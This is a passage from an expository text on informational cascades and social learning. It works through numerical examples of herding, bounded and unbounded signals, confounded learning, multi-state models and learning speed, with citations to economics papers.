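Suppose that the prior has a mean of 20 and is as precise as one signal. The first person's signal is 26, so she guesses 23, and everyone can work out her signal from her guess. The second person's signal is 14, so he guesses the average of 20, 26 and 14, which is 20. The third person could work out both signals, but he needs only the second person's guess, which already combines them with the prior. The hundredth person gives her own signal a weight of only 1/101. Guesses therefore become very similar, but each still depends slightly on that person's signal. The hundredth person guesses as accurately as if she had seen all the earlier signals. This depends on seeing the guesses exactly, since even a small error in observing them can hide such small differences.

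In the model with one correct number, the best choice is the number most likely to be correct. New evidence can change that number's probability a lot without changing the choice. The third person chooses 0.62 whether her signal is 0.35, her signal is 0.36 or she has no signal, so nobody can infer her evidence from her choice. Banerjee conjectured that choices would typically reveal the evidence if payoffs changed smoothly and the options were about as varied as the signals. He also thought that people could reveal more by varying how much they invested, though some investments, such as machines, come in only a few sizes.

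Smooth payoffs do not always prevent cascades. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, place the options on a circle, and people lose the square of the shortest distance from their choice to the correct point. Two arcs of unequal length make up the circle, and each signal favours one of them. Signals never distinguish between points in the same arc, so the best choice is always the midpoint of one of the arcs. If the first person's signal favours the shorter arc, she chooses its midpoint. Even if the second person's signal favours the longer arc, the two signals together still make points in the shorter arc more likely, so he chooses the same midpoint whatever his signal, and a cascade begins. With three arcs and three signals, people choose points other than the midpoints, which reveals their signals, and cascades do not occur.

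### Exactly when finer choices prevent cascades

*On the role of responsiveness in rational herds* (Ali, 2018) gives a general condition for problems with two states, 0 and 1. A decision problem is responsive if any change in a person's belief changes her best action. In the standard example, from Lee (1993), people choose a number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from the state. The best choice is the probability a person assigns to state 1, so someone who thinks state 1 is 63 percent likely chooses 0.63. In a responsive problem, each choice reveals the chooser's belief and hence her signal, so the crowd learns the truth as surely as if all the signals were public, even if the signals are weak.

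Learning can fail if the action that is best for someone certain of the state is also best for someone nearly certain of it. This condition holds in every problem with finitely many actions and in some with a continuous range. Ali (2018) proves in *Herding with costly information* that in such problems there is always some chance that the crowd never learns the truth if signals are bounded, meaning that every private belief stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. Ali's example with a continuous range is Lee's problem without the numbers below 1/4. Anyone who thinks state 1 is less than 25 percent likely chooses 1/4, whether she thinks it is 20 percent likely or 2 percent likely.

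A surplus of only three misleading signals can trap a crowd at 1/4. Suppose that the states are initially equally likely and each signal is right 70 percent of the time. After three more signals for state 0 than for state 1, the public belief in state 1 is 7 percent. One signal for state 1 would raise it only to 16 percent, so everyone chooses 1/4 from then on and their choices reveal nothing more about their signals. If the state is in fact 1, this happens with probability (3/7)³, or about 8 percent. The crowd cannot get stuck in the same way when it wrongly favours state 1, because choices near 1 still vary with beliefs.

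The same thing happens when people decide how much to invest. In one of Ali's examples, a person with wealth of 1 and logarithmic utility can put any part of it into an asset that multiplies the money by k if it is good and loses it all if it is bad. Someone who thinks the asset is good with probability μ invests (kμ − 1)/(k − 1) if this is positive and nothing otherwise. With k = 2, a person who is 60 percent confident invests a fifth of her wealth, while people who are 45 percent and 5 percent confident both invest nothing. Investors can therefore stay out of a good asset forever, but they cannot keep investing in a bad one forever, because the amounts they invest reveal their signals.

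A gap in the middle of the range does less harm. Suppose that in Lee's problem people cannot choose a number between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the prior probability of state 1 is 45 percent. If signals are right only 52 percent of the time, the first person's belief becomes either 43 or 47 percent. She chooses 0.4 in both cases, and so does everyone after her. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, she chooses 0.26 or 0.66 and learning continues. The example fits Ali's result that any unresponsive problem leads to incomplete learning for some combinations of priors and signals. In setting out conditions, Lee also stresses that the set of actions should have no gaps.

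Adding a single option can even make the crowd worse off. Suppose people in Lee's problem may choose only 0 or 1, the prior is even, and signals are right 70 percent of the time. The first person follows her signal and has an expected loss of 0.3. If 1/2 is also available, choosing it gives a certain loss of 0.25, so she chooses it whatever her signal, and so does everyone after her. The loss stays at 0.25. With only two options, the expected loss would have fallen to 0.155 for people far down the queue, if people follow their own signals in a tie.

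Problems in which a continuous range of actions hides beliefs are mathematically exceptional. *Inferring beliefs from actions* (Arieli and Mueller-Frank, 2017) shows that for "generic" continuous payoffs, the best action reveals the chooser's beliefs if and only if the set of actions has no isolated points, meaning that no action stands apart from all the others. But "generic" refers to the space of all possible payoff functions, so the exceptions may still be common in practice. For example, a rule against investing negative amounts is enough to create one.

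## Strong and weak private evidence: when the crowd finds the truth

Even a crowd that can only adopt or reject can find the truth if private signals are sometimes strong enough. The earlier proof that a cascade must start assumed a finite list of signals, each of limited strength. Smith and Sørensen allow signals to follow any distribution, as long as no signal reveals the answer with certainty.

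A test that is right 90 percent of the time gives bounded signals, because the private belief it produces is always 10 or 90 percent, never closer to certainty. Signals are unbounded if private beliefs can come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. For example, the signal might be a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if adopting is right and 2 − 2s if it is wrong. The private belief that adopting is right is then s, so a signal of 0.999 gives odds of 999 to 1, and stronger signals are possible though rare.

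Smith and Sørensen prove that when there are two states and everyone has the same goal, the crowd learns the truth if signals are unbounded. If signals are bounded, it may settle on the wrong action. (With more states or differing tastes, the conditions change.)

### Where the public belief can come to rest

Both results follow from how the public belief moves, meaning the belief of an onlooker who sees only the choices. She cannot expect the next choice to raise or lower her belief on average, because she would then have reason to change it already. Her expected belief after the next choice therefore equals her current belief, which makes the public belief a martingale.

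In the unbounded example with an even prior, one adoption raises the public belief that adopting is the right choice to 75 percent. The second person adopts with probability 84.4 percent, which raises the belief to 83.3 percent, and otherwise rejects, which lowers it to 30 percent. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 75 percent. The public belief is a martingale, and because it stays between 0 and 1, the martingale convergence theorem implies that it converges to some value with probability one.

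The public belief can settle only at certainty or at a value where no signal can change the action. If it settled at any other value, the onlooker would see an endless series of people, each adopting with about the same probability, and that probability would differ between the two states. As in the proof for a finite list of signals, she could eventually identify the state from their choices, so her belief would not have settled there.

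The crowd also cannot become certain of the wrong answer. Given the true state, the odds against that state are a martingale too. If they start at 1 to 1, the chance that they ever reach 1,000 to 1 is at most one in 1,000, and the chance that they grow without limit is zero.

If private signals are unbounded, a strong enough signal can overturn any public belief short of certainty, so the public belief must converge to certainty in the truth. If signals are bounded, the public belief cannot get near certainty, because once it outweighs the strongest contrary signal, choices reveal nothing and the belief stops changing.

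### One contrary choice against a long run

Settled beliefs do not by themselves imply that people end up doing the same thing, since someone with a strong enough signal could still choose differently. Smith and Sørensen close this gap by showing that after any choice, the public belief favours that choice, however many earlier people chose otherwise. They call this the overturning principle.

This is because a person rejects only if the public evidence and her own signal together make rejection more likely to be right. The onlooker does not know her signal, but every signal that could have led her to reject would have put her probability that adopting is right below one half. The onlooker's belief is an average of those probabilities, so it is also below one half.

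In the unbounded example, each adoption in an unbroken run adds 2 to the odds in favor of adopting, so after 100 adoptions they stand at 201 to 1. At those odds, the chance that the next person rejects is only about 7 in 100,000. But a single rejection would outweigh the whole run, moving the odds to 201 to 403, or about two to one against adopting.

If people kept switching between the two actions forever, the public belief would therefore keep crossing one half and could settle only there. But it settles at a different value, so people must eventually stop switching. A herd always forms, and with unbounded signals it always chooses the right action.

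The principle depends on everyone knowing that the others are rational and share their goal. Smith and Sørensen consider a population in which a few people always take the same action whatever they know. An onlooker then thinks a very surprising choice probably came from one of these people, so it hardly changes her belief when that belief is near its resting point.

### A bounded example in full

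Suppose that the prior is even and that the signal s is again a number between 0 and 1, but its density is 1/2 + s if adopting is right and 3/2 − s if it is wrong. The private belief that adopting is right is 1/4 + s/2, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so the strongest signals multiply or divide the odds by 3. A person deciding alone adopts if s is above 1/2 and is wrong with probability 3/8.

A later person adopts if her signal is above a cutoff s\*, which depends on the public belief. If that belief is q, the cutoff is 3/2 − 2q. The probability of a signal above s\* is (1 − s\*)(2 + s\*)/2 if adopting is right and (1 − s\*)(2 − s\*)/2 if it is wrong. An adoption therefore multiplies the public odds by

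(2 + s\*) / (2 − s\*)

The first person's cutoff is 1/2, so her adoption multiplies the odds by 5/3 and raises the public belief to 62.5 percent. The second person's cutoff is 1/4. If he adopts, the odds rise by a factor of 9/7 and the belief reaches 68.2 percent. After four adoptions in a row the belief is 72.7 percent, and after eight it is 74.7 percent.

The belief never reaches 75 percent, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. While the odds are below 3, each adoption leaves between five eighths and three quarters of the gap between the odds and 3. The cutoff therefore stays above zero, and someone with a low enough signal would still reject. By symmetry, a run of rejections takes the belief towards 25 percent without reaching it, so a cascade never starts in either direction.

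A herd still forms, because the chance of a rejection falls so fast during a run of adoptions that from some point on nobody rejects. Everyone adopts, starting with the first person, in about 44 percent of queues if adopting is right and about 15 percent if it is wrong. Other queues settle only after some switching. A rejection after a long run of adoptions lowers the odds that adopting is right from nearly 3 to 1 to just below 1 to 1, so the crowd is almost back where it started.

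The public belief is a martingale, so its average stays at its starting value of 1/2. It ends at either 1/4 or 3/4, so each endpoint must have probability 1/2. At either endpoint the crowd's action is right with probability 3/4, so the herd is wrong with probability exactly 1/4. The first person is wrong 37.5 percent of the time, the second 34.4 percent and the third 32.2 percent, and the error rate tends to 25 percent as more people act.

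A prior that favours one action makes the crowd more accurate only if it is strong enough to decide everyone's action from the start. With any prior between 1/4 and 3/4, the belief ends at one of those two values, so the herd is still wrong one time in four. The prior changes only how often each kind of mistake occurs. If the prior probability that adopting is right is 60 percent, the crowd wrongly adopts in 43.75 percent of the cases where adopting is wrong, and wrongly rejects in 12.5 percent of the cases where adopting is right.

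*Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) gives a general formula for signals that are symmetric between the two states. The chance of a wrong herd is 1/(R + 1) if the prior is even, the strongest signal multiplies the odds by R, and no choice can move the belief past the point where it settles. The crowd is then only as accurate as one person with the strongest possible signal.

They use the formula to study what happens when everyone gets a small, known reward for endorsing one of two accounts, whether or not it is true. Suppose R = 3 and the reward is worth a quarter of the value of being right. If the favoured account is false, the reward raises the chance of a herd on it from 1/4 to 1/2. Later people know about the reward and discount the endorsements correctly, but the herd is still wrong more often.

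Writers use different terms for a belief that approaches its resting point without reaching it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* calls this a limit cascade. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) states that cascades occur with probability one whenever signals are bounded, which is true only if "cascade" includes limit cascades. The difference hardly matters to the people in the queue, since the crowd may be wrong forever in either case.

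### When continuous signals do produce a cascade

Cascades can also start when signals vary continuously, if a single choice can move the public belief from a point where signals affect choices to one where they do not. Herrera and Hörner (2012), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Information Cascades*, look for the property of signals that prevents such jumps.

They compare the public odds before and after an adoption. At the boundary of the cascade region everyone adopts, so an adoption leaves the odds unchanged. If higher odds before an adoption always mean higher odds after it, then odds that start below the boundary must stay below it. This condition can fail because people adopt on weaker signals when the public belief is higher, which makes each adoption weaker evidence. That can outweigh the higher starting odds.

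Herrera and Hörner state the condition in terms of hazard rates. The hazard rate at a cutoff is the density of signals there divided by the probability of a signal above it. The hazard ratio is the hazard rate when adopting is right divided by the hazard rate when it is wrong, and the odds after an adoption equal one divided by this ratio. If the hazard ratio always rises with the cutoff, no cascade of adoption can start after the first person. The matching condition for rejections uses the probability of a signal below the cutoff instead. The bounded example satisfies both conditions.

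A finite list of signals always violates these conditions. Suppose that only people with the best signal adopt at first, and that the public belief then rises until people with a middling signal adopt too. An adoption suddenly becomes much weaker evidence, so it leads to lower odds than it would have just before the change. When the public belief is just below the level where this happens, one adoption may be enough to push it across the boundary. This is how cascades start in the binary model.

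The conditions are sufficient to prevent cascades but not necessary, despite the paper's title. Ban and Koren (2020), in *A Practical Approach to Social Learning*, give a counterexample in which each person receives a favourable or unfavourable signal and privately knows how accurate it is. Accuracies are spread evenly between 56 and 80 percent. Cascades begin at odds of 4 to 1, because the best signal is 80 percent accurate.

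When the odds are just under 1.27 to 1, only people with favourable signals adopt, and an adoption raises the odds to about 2.7. If the odds start slightly higher, some people with weak unfavourable signals also adopt, so an adoption leaves the odds slightly lower than 2.7. The hazard condition therefore fails, but no cascade starts, because the odds remain well below the boundary of 4. If accuracies instead run from 65 to 80 percent and the public belief is 64 percent, one adoption raises the odds from 1.78 to 4.69 and a cascade begins. Ban and Koren find that cascades become possible when the lowest accuracy reaches about 62 percent. The correct test for whether a cascade can start is whether one person's choice can move the odds from inside the boundary to outside it.

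Cascades are more likely when weak signals are missing. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that no cascade can start after the first person if weak evidence is at least as common as strong evidence, that is, if private beliefs become no more frequent as they move away from one half in either direction. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) rules out such cascades under a different condition, on the shape of the distribution of the logarithm of the private odds. Some distributions meet one condition but not the other.

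When a choice can carry the belief past the boundary, the crowd ends up with more evidence than the strongest single signal provides, and rewards can have the opposite of the effect described above. In an example by Gradwohl and colleagues, people receive tests that are 75 or 90 percent accurate. Raising the reward for one account from 3/7 to 7/13 of the value of being right lowers the chance of a false consensus on it from 16.3 to 15.6 percent. This happens because the larger reward makes a first endorsement such weak evidence that it no longer starts a cascade alone. Gradwohl and colleagues also show that a large enough increase in the reward makes false consensus more likely again.

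### Strong evidence on one side only

Private signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence for one state but only limited evidence for the other. Smith and colleagues give the example of an economist who must write either a low-brow or a high-brow theory paper, only one of which will succeed. The economist receives a signal s between 0 and 1. It is uniformly distributed if the low-brow paper would succeed, and has density 2s if the high-brow paper would. A signal near 0 is almost conclusive evidence for the low-brow paper, but no signal can more than double the odds on the high-brow paper.

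They study a professor and one student, but the same rule determines the outcome for an endless line of economists who each choose selfishly. With an even prior, each high-brow paper adds one half to the odds on high-brow work. The first low-brow paper lowers those odds to exactly 1 to 2, however many high-brow papers came before it. After that, no signal is strong enough to make a high-brow paper the better choice, so everyone writes low-brow papers.

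If low-brow work pays, somebody eventually receives a low enough signal, and the crowd always ends up right. If high-brow work pays, the chance that nobody ever writes a low-brow paper is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

so half of all crowds get stuck on the wrong kind of paper. A crowd can get stuck only on an action against which the evidence is limited.

In such cases, one choice can also move the belief well past the boundary. Herrera and Hörner give an example in which evidence for investing can be arbitrarily strong but evidence against it is limited, and a cascade of investment starts once the odds exceed 3 to 2. If the odds are 4 to 3, a single investment raises them to 12 to 7.

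### What the distinction means for a finite crowd

No finite set of data can show whether signals are unbounded, because extremely strong signals that almost never occur look the same in the data as signals that cannot occur. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* therefore treats the choice between assuming bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience. It also notes that much real information comes in a few coarse values, such as a course grade or a friend's yes or no about a film. If getting a signal has even a small cost, people eventually stop acquiring signals, and learning ends even if signals are unbounded.

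Familiar statistical models can suggest more extreme evidence than real instruments provide. Suppose that a reading equals 1 in one state and −1 in the other, plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 5 then gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, and higher readings give more. But if the instrument fails one time in a thousand and then shows a random number between −10 and 10, an extreme reading is probably a fault. No reading then gives odds above about 330 to 1, so signals are bounded. A bound this high does little harm, because with an even prior the crowd ends up wrong at most about one time in 330.

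How often strong signals occur matters more than whether they are possible. Ban and Koren compare queues in which each person's accuracy is spread evenly between 50 percent and some maximum. The maximum is 75 percent in the bounded example above and 100 percent in the unbounded one. The table shows, for an even prior, the chance that the next person breaks away from a run of identical choices.

| Identical choices so far | Bounded: public belief | Bounded: leaves a right crowd | Bounded: leaves a wrong crowd | Unbounded: public belief | Unbounded: leaves a right crowd | Unbounded: leaves a wrong crowd |
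|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% | 75.0% | 6.3% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 7.7% | 19.5% | 83.3% | 2.8% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 72.7% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 90.0% | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 74.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 94.4% | 0.3% | 10.8% |

After eight identical choices, people are equally unlikely to leave a correct crowd whether private signals are bounded or unbounded, but they are about ten times as likely to leave a wrong crowd when signals are unbounded. The first eight people are all wrong 15 percent of the time with bounded signals and 3.9 percent of the time with unbounded ones. Part of the difference arises because people with unbounded signals are better informed to begin with. Deciding alone, they would be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for people with bounded signals.

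Suppose each person in the bounded queue has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a signal from the unbounded example instead. Signals are then unbounded, so an endless queue is certain to find the truth. But the chance that anyone among the first thousand people draws such a signal is only about 0.1 percent, so the thousandth person is still wrong about one time in four.

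## More than two possible truths, and people with different tastes

When there are two states and everyone has the same goal, unbounded signals guarantee that the crowd finds the truth. If people want different things, the crowd can fail to find it, however strong their signals are.

### When opposite tastes cancel out

Suppose one of the restaurants A and B serves spicy food and the other mild, and nobody knows which is which. Half the diners want spicy food and half want mild. Every diner values getting the food they want at 3 and A's garden at 1. Newcomers see where earlier diners went but not which food those diners wanted. The signal s comes from the unbounded example, so s is the private belief that A is the spicy restaurant.

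Someone who wants spicy food goes to A if she thinks the chance that A is spicy is above one third. Someone who wants mild food goes to A if he thinks that chance is below two thirds. When the public belief is one half, they choose A with these probabilities:

| Diner | If A is spicy | If B is spicy |
|---|---|---|
| Wants spicy food | 8/9 | 4/9 |
| Wants mild food | 4/9 | 8/9 |
| Unknown taste | 2/3 | 2/3 |

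Newcomers therefore learn nothing from the choice of a diner whose taste they don't know, and the public belief stays at one half forever. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning. It differs from a cascade because signals still affect what each diner does, and from a herd because a third of diners keep going to B. Diners get the food they want 72 percent of the time, as often as they would if they could not see one another. If newcomers knew the earlier diners' tastes, they could learn from every choice. For example, seeing a spicy-food lover choose A would double the odds that A is spicy.

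A crowd can also reach this position gradually. Suppose the prior probability that A is spicy is two thirds. A mild-food lover who has not yet seen a signal is then indifferent between the restaurants, so his choice depends more on his signal than a spicy-food lover's does. A diner's choice of A is therefore evidence that A is mild, and lowers the odds that it is spicy from 2 to 1.74. A choice of B raises them to 2.59. As more diners choose A, the odds approach 1 but never fall below it.

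The public belief must therefore end either at one half or at certainty that A is spicy. Its average has to stay at two thirds, so it ends at one half with probability two thirds. If A is spicy, the crowd gets stuck at one half half the time. If B is spicy, the crowd always gets stuck there, because it cannot become certain of something false.

Confounding can occur even when the two types are unequal in number. If 70 percent of diners want spicy food, the two types' choices cancel out at a public belief of 81 percent. If fewer than 20 percent or more than 80 percent want it, the larger group's choices outweigh the smaller group's at every belief, and the crowd learns. Confounding also requires opposed tastes. If all diners wanted spicy food and differed only in how much they liked the garden, every diner would be more likely to choose A when A was spicy.

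### When varied tastes help

Differences in taste can also keep a crowd learning. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2003), in *Social Learning with Private and Common Values*, study people whose payoffs depend on the state and on a private taste that varies from person to person. They find that, under weak conditions, the choices always reveal the state as the number of people grows.

For example, suppose the better of two restaurants, A and B, is worth 1 to everyone, the other is worth 0, and each person's private signal is right 70 percent of the time. Each person also has a private liking for A that is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 1. Someone who believes with probability x that A is better then chooses A with probability x. Without the private tastes, a cascade would start once the odds passed 7 to 3. With them, signals still affect choices when the public belief in A is 99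 percent. A diner then chooses B with probability 0.99 percent if A is better and 1.74 percent if B is better, so seeing one diner choose B lowers the odds on A from 99:1 to about 56:1.

The crowd keeps learning because tastes vary enough that some people are always close to indifferent, so their signals decide what they do. If the private liking were never worth more than 0.5 in either direction, everyone would go to A once the public belief passed 87.5 percent. Even when the crowd does learn, Goeree and colleagues note that beliefs may be concentrated on the wrong state for a long time and then shift suddenly to the right one.

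### Rejecting a wrong action without knowing the right one

Arieli and Mueller-Frank proved in 2021 that, with three or more states, the crowd learns whatever its preferences if signals can make each state arbitrarily likely compared with all the others combined. This condition naturally extends the idea of unbounded signals, but many ordinary signals don't meet it.

Suppose that the state is 1, 2 or 3 and that each person sees a reading equal to the state plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Very low readings make state 1 almost certain, and very high ones make state 3 almost certain. The best evidence for state 2 is a reading of exactly 2, which is only somewhat less likely in states 1 and 3. If the states are equally likely beforehand, this reading raises the probability of state 2 from one third to only 45 percent.

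Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, show that the crowd can still learn under a weaker condition called excludability. It holds if, for every pair of actions, signals can make the states where the first is better arbitrarily likely relative to the states where the second is better, and vice versa. In other words, one person's evidence must be able to displace any wrong action, even if it cannot identify the right one.

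Suppose the state is the right dose of a medicine, and people choose a dose of 1, 2 or 3 and lose the square of their error. The right dose is 2, but the crowd is 98 percent sure that it is 1 and gives the other two doses 1 percent each. Someone with a reading of 3.7 still thinks 1 is most likely to be right and gives 2 only a 7 percent chance, but she takes 2 because the risk that the right dose is 3 is large enough. About 4.5 percent of people get a reading high enough to abandon dose 1, so the wrong herd cannot last.

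Normal errors work this way whenever preferences have single-crossing differences, meaning that as the state rises, the preference between any two actions switches at most once. A higher state always favours a higher dose, so extreme readings, high or low, are enough to displace any wrong dose.

### A third action, and a different kind of error

In an example by Chen, investors decide in turn whether to buy a share that may be undervalued (state 1), fairly valued (state 2) or overvalued (state 3). Their readings have normal errors, as before. Buying earns 1 if the share is undervalued, and also if it is overvalued, because investors can ride the bubble. It loses 1 if the share is fairly valued, and staying out earns nothing. An investor therefore buys unless she thinks fair valuation is more than 50 percent likely. If the three states are equally likely beforehand, no reading can raise that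 probability above 45 percent, so everyone buys whatever their reading. They are all wrong if the share is fairly valued, which has a probability of one third.

Excludability fails here because no signal can make state 2 arbitrarily likely compared with states 1 and 3 together. But giving investors one more option restores learning. Suppose they can also sell a small amount, which earns 2 if the share is overvalued and loses 2 otherwise. The first investor now sells if her reading is above 3.01, so if she buys, others infer that her reading was lower and think overvaluation less likely. After two purchases, an investor with a reading between about 2.03 and 3.03 thinks fair valuation is more likely than not and stays out. If the share is fairly valued, this happens about a third of the time.

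Chen proves that with the third action the crowd learns from every prior. Excludability still fails, because the comparison between buying and staying out has not changed. So excludability, which guarantees learning, is not necessary for it.

Changing the distribution of the errors can make learning fail again. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which produces large positive errors more often than the normal distribution does, no reading can multiply the odds of state 2 against state 1 by more than 2.72, or those of state 3 against state 1 by more than 7.39. When the crowd is 90 percent sure that the share is undervalued and gives the other states 5 percent each, every investor buys whatever her reading. Chen shows that, with Gumbel errors, a wrong herd on buying has a positive probability from every prior that gives each state some chance.

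Chen's general condition, escapability, holds if, for every action, signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence that the action is not best. Without escapability, learning fails from at least one prior. A weaker, pairwise version compares one state where the action is best with one where it is not. If even this version fails, as in the Gumbel example, learning fails from every prior that gives every state positive probability. The example with normal errors and two actions satisfies the pairwise version but not escapability.

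Escapability does not guarantee learning in general, because someone may be almost certain that an action is wrong without knowing which alternative is better, and the wrong action may still be her safest choice. When the states lie on a line, higher signals favour higher states, and each of finitely many actions is the only best one on an unbroken range of states, the crowd learns from every prior if escapability holds. Without escapability, learning in these problems fails from every prior that gives each state a positive probability.

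### When the starting belief matters

With two states and finitely many actions, whether learning can fail does not depend on the prior, as long as the prior rules out neither state. Kartik and colleagues conjecture in a working paper that this also holds with two actions and more than two states. Chen disproves the conjecture with an example in which the first action is best in states 1 and 3, the second is best in state 2, and the payoffs are the same as for buying and staying out.

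Each signal in the example is a positive or negative number. A negative signal multiplies the odds of state 1 against state 2 by its absolute value, which can be anything above zero, and leaves the odds of state 3 against state 2 unchanged. A positive signal multiplies the odds of state 3 against state 2 by its value and leaves the odds of state 1 against state 2 unchanged. A cascade on the first action therefore occurs when states 1 and 3 are each at least as likely as state 2.

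Suppose the prior probabilities of the three states are 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14. The odds relative to state 2 are then 0.57 for state 1 and 0.43 for state 3. If the first two people choose the first action, these odds rise to 1.02 and 0.72. After that, only a small negative signal makes anyone choose the second action, and such a signal is equally likely in states 2 and 3. Further choices of the first action therefore raise the odds of state 1 without limit and leave those of state 3 at 0.72, so the crowd becomes certain of state 1 without ever entering a cascade.

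If the prior probabilities are instead 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14, a run of the same choices raises the odds of the first and third states relative to the second equally, and both approach 1. The belief settles at one third for each state. At that belief, everyone takes the first action and is wrong one time in three.

The second kind of prior is rare. Chen proves that outside the cascade region, learning can fail only from a set of priors with zero area. In this example, a crowd that learns also finds out which of states 1 and 3 is true, although this doesn't affect what anyone should do. The result survives a small change to the signals in one direction, but a small change in the other direction makes learning fail from every prior that gives each state some chance.

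In such a problem, a public announcement can move a crowd's belief out of the cascade region to a point from which the crowd will almost certainly learn the truth. The prior can matter even with two states when people see outcomes instead of choices. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) study this setting in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*.

### When people share their sources

Signals have so far been independent given the state. Awaya and Krishna (2026), in *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, drop this assumption in a model with two states and two actions. With a fixed probability, each person's signal repeats the previous person's, as if both had read the same newsletter. Otherwise, it is a fresh draw. Each signal on its own is as accurate as before. A herd always forms, and it may be wrong.

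If everyone receives the same signal, the herd is wrong whenever that signal is wrong, so one might expect more repetition of signals always to do more harm. In one of Awaya and Krishna's examples, the prior probability that adopting is right is 60 percent, and signals are right 70 percent of the time. If the first person adopts, everyone does. With independent signals, if the first two people reject, everyone after them does too, and the chance of a wrong herd is 22.0 percent.

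As repetition becomes more likely, the second rejection becomes weaker evidence, because that person may only have repeated the first person's signal. Once the probability of repetition reaches one third, someone with a favourable signal adopts even after two rejections, so a herd needs a third rejection. At that point the chance of a wrong herd drops from 25.2 to 22.3 percent. Awaya and Krishna prove that, in general, the chance of a wrong herd rises smoothly with repetition except at infinitely many points, where it drops suddenly because people start to need more evidence before they ignore their own signals.

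Awaya and Krishna prove that some repetition can even be better than none when signals are only slightly more accurate than the prior. If signals are right 62 percent of the time and the prior is still 60 percent, the chance of a wrong herd is 31.2 percent with independent signals and 29.4 percent if one signal in eleven repeats the one before.

Repetition also makes it harder to tell whether people are behaving rationally. Adopting after ten rejections in a row would look irrational if signals were independent, but it can be the best choice with enough repetition.

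### Ranking many items

When the unknown fact is a ranking, a separate herd can form on each pair of items. In *Social Learning of Ranking*, Haddadan and Gao (2026) study people who each compare one randomly chosen pair from a list of n items, using a private signal about that pair and the earlier answers about it. Each pair is then a separate copy of the binary model in which people follow their own signals in a tie. Once a cascade starts on a pair, everyone who compares it later gives the same answer. If signals are right with probability p = 0.7, that answer is correct 84.5 percent of the time. The number of people needed before every pair is almost certainly in a cascade grows in proportion to n² log n.

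With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and at p = 0.7 about 770 of them freeze in the wrong order. Counting each item's wins still recovers much of the ranking. On average the best item wins about 84 of its 99 comparisons and an item in the middle wins about 50, so their totals are easy to tell apart. But the second-best item wins about 83, and chance typically moves an item's total by three or four, so the counts can identify a group of leading items but not reliably the best one.

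Haddadan and Gao's results follow this pattern. Known algorithms can identify a group of top items whose size grows like log n, using only the frozen answers. An organiser who chooses which pairs people compare needs far fewer people than there are pairs, and can narrow the group further, but with a higher chance of failure. To narrow it to a fixed number of items, their method also uses a few stubborn people who report their own signals and ignore everyone else's.

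These results depend on people ignoring what others said about different pairs. If the crowd ranked X above Y and Y above Z, that is good reason to expect X to beat Z, but people in the model do not use this evidence. The guarantees for an organiser who chooses the pairs also involve very large constants. At p = 0.7, the proof covers only lists of more than ten trillion items, so it shows how the number of people needed grows with the length of the list, but not how many people a list of ordinary length would need.

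## How fast a crowd learns and whether policy can speed it up

A crowd with unbounded private signals is certain to learn the truth eventually, but many people may choose wrongly first. The earlier unbounded example, with densities 2s and 2 − 2s, is the uniform case, because private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when averaged over the two states.

After n adoptions in a row, the public odds for adopting are 1 + 2n to 1. Person number k in such a run therefore rejects only if her private belief is below 1/(2k). If adopting is wrong, she adopts anyway with probability (1 − 1/(2k))². The chance that the first n people are all wrong is the product of these terms:

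(1/2)² × (3/4)² × (5/6)² × … × (1 − 1/(2n))² ≈ 1/(πn)

This chance is 3.1 percent for ten people, 0.32 percent for a hundred and 0.03 percent for a thousand. The run of mistakes is certain to end, but its expected length is the sum of these chances over all n, which is infinite because they shrink only about as fast as 1/n. The total number of mistakes is therefore finite with probability one, but its expected value is infinite.

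However, the sum grows very slowly. The opening run contributes an average of 2.3 mistakes among the first thousand people and 4.5 among the first million, and each further tenfold increase in the number of people adds about 0.7.

### How common strong signals must be

Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices over an endless sequence of agents is finite. They find a test that depends only on the private signals. Let F(x) be the probability, averaged over the two states, that a private belief is below x. When signals are symmetric between the states, learning is efficient exactly when

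∫₀¹ dx / F(x) is finite.

The test gives the same answer whether each person sees all the earlier choices or only the last one. The second case shows where the integral comes from. Suppose the last person was wrong with probability x. The next person departs from that choice only if her private belief in it is below x. As Rosenberg and Vieille show in the supplement to their paper, her chance of being wrong is lower than x by twice the area under F between 0 and x, which for small x is roughly x times F(x). The crowd therefore needs about dx/(xF(x)) people to reduce the chance of error by a small amount dx. Each of them makes x mistakes on average, so this step adds about dx/F(x) mistakes, and summing the steps gives the integral.

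In the uniform case F(x) = x, and the integral of 1/x is infinite, though it diverges only logarithmically. The first person has a 25 percent chance of error, and if one person's chance of error is x, the next person's is x − x². The hundredth person is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. On average there are 5.4 mistakes among the first thousand people and 12.3 among the first million. If everyone could see all the earlier signals, the chance of error after n signals would be at most half of (π/4)ⁿ, and there would be fewer than two mistakes on average even in an infinite sequence of people.

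More generally, suppose F(x) shrinks like x^α as x approaches zero. A larger α means that very strong signals are rarer, and learning is efficient only if α is below 1. If α = 2, a signal ten times as strong is a hundred times as rare, and the chance of error falls roughly like 1/(2√n). The first million people then make about a thousand mistakes, far fewer than the average of about 247,000 in the binary model with coin tosses and signals that are right 70 percent of the time.

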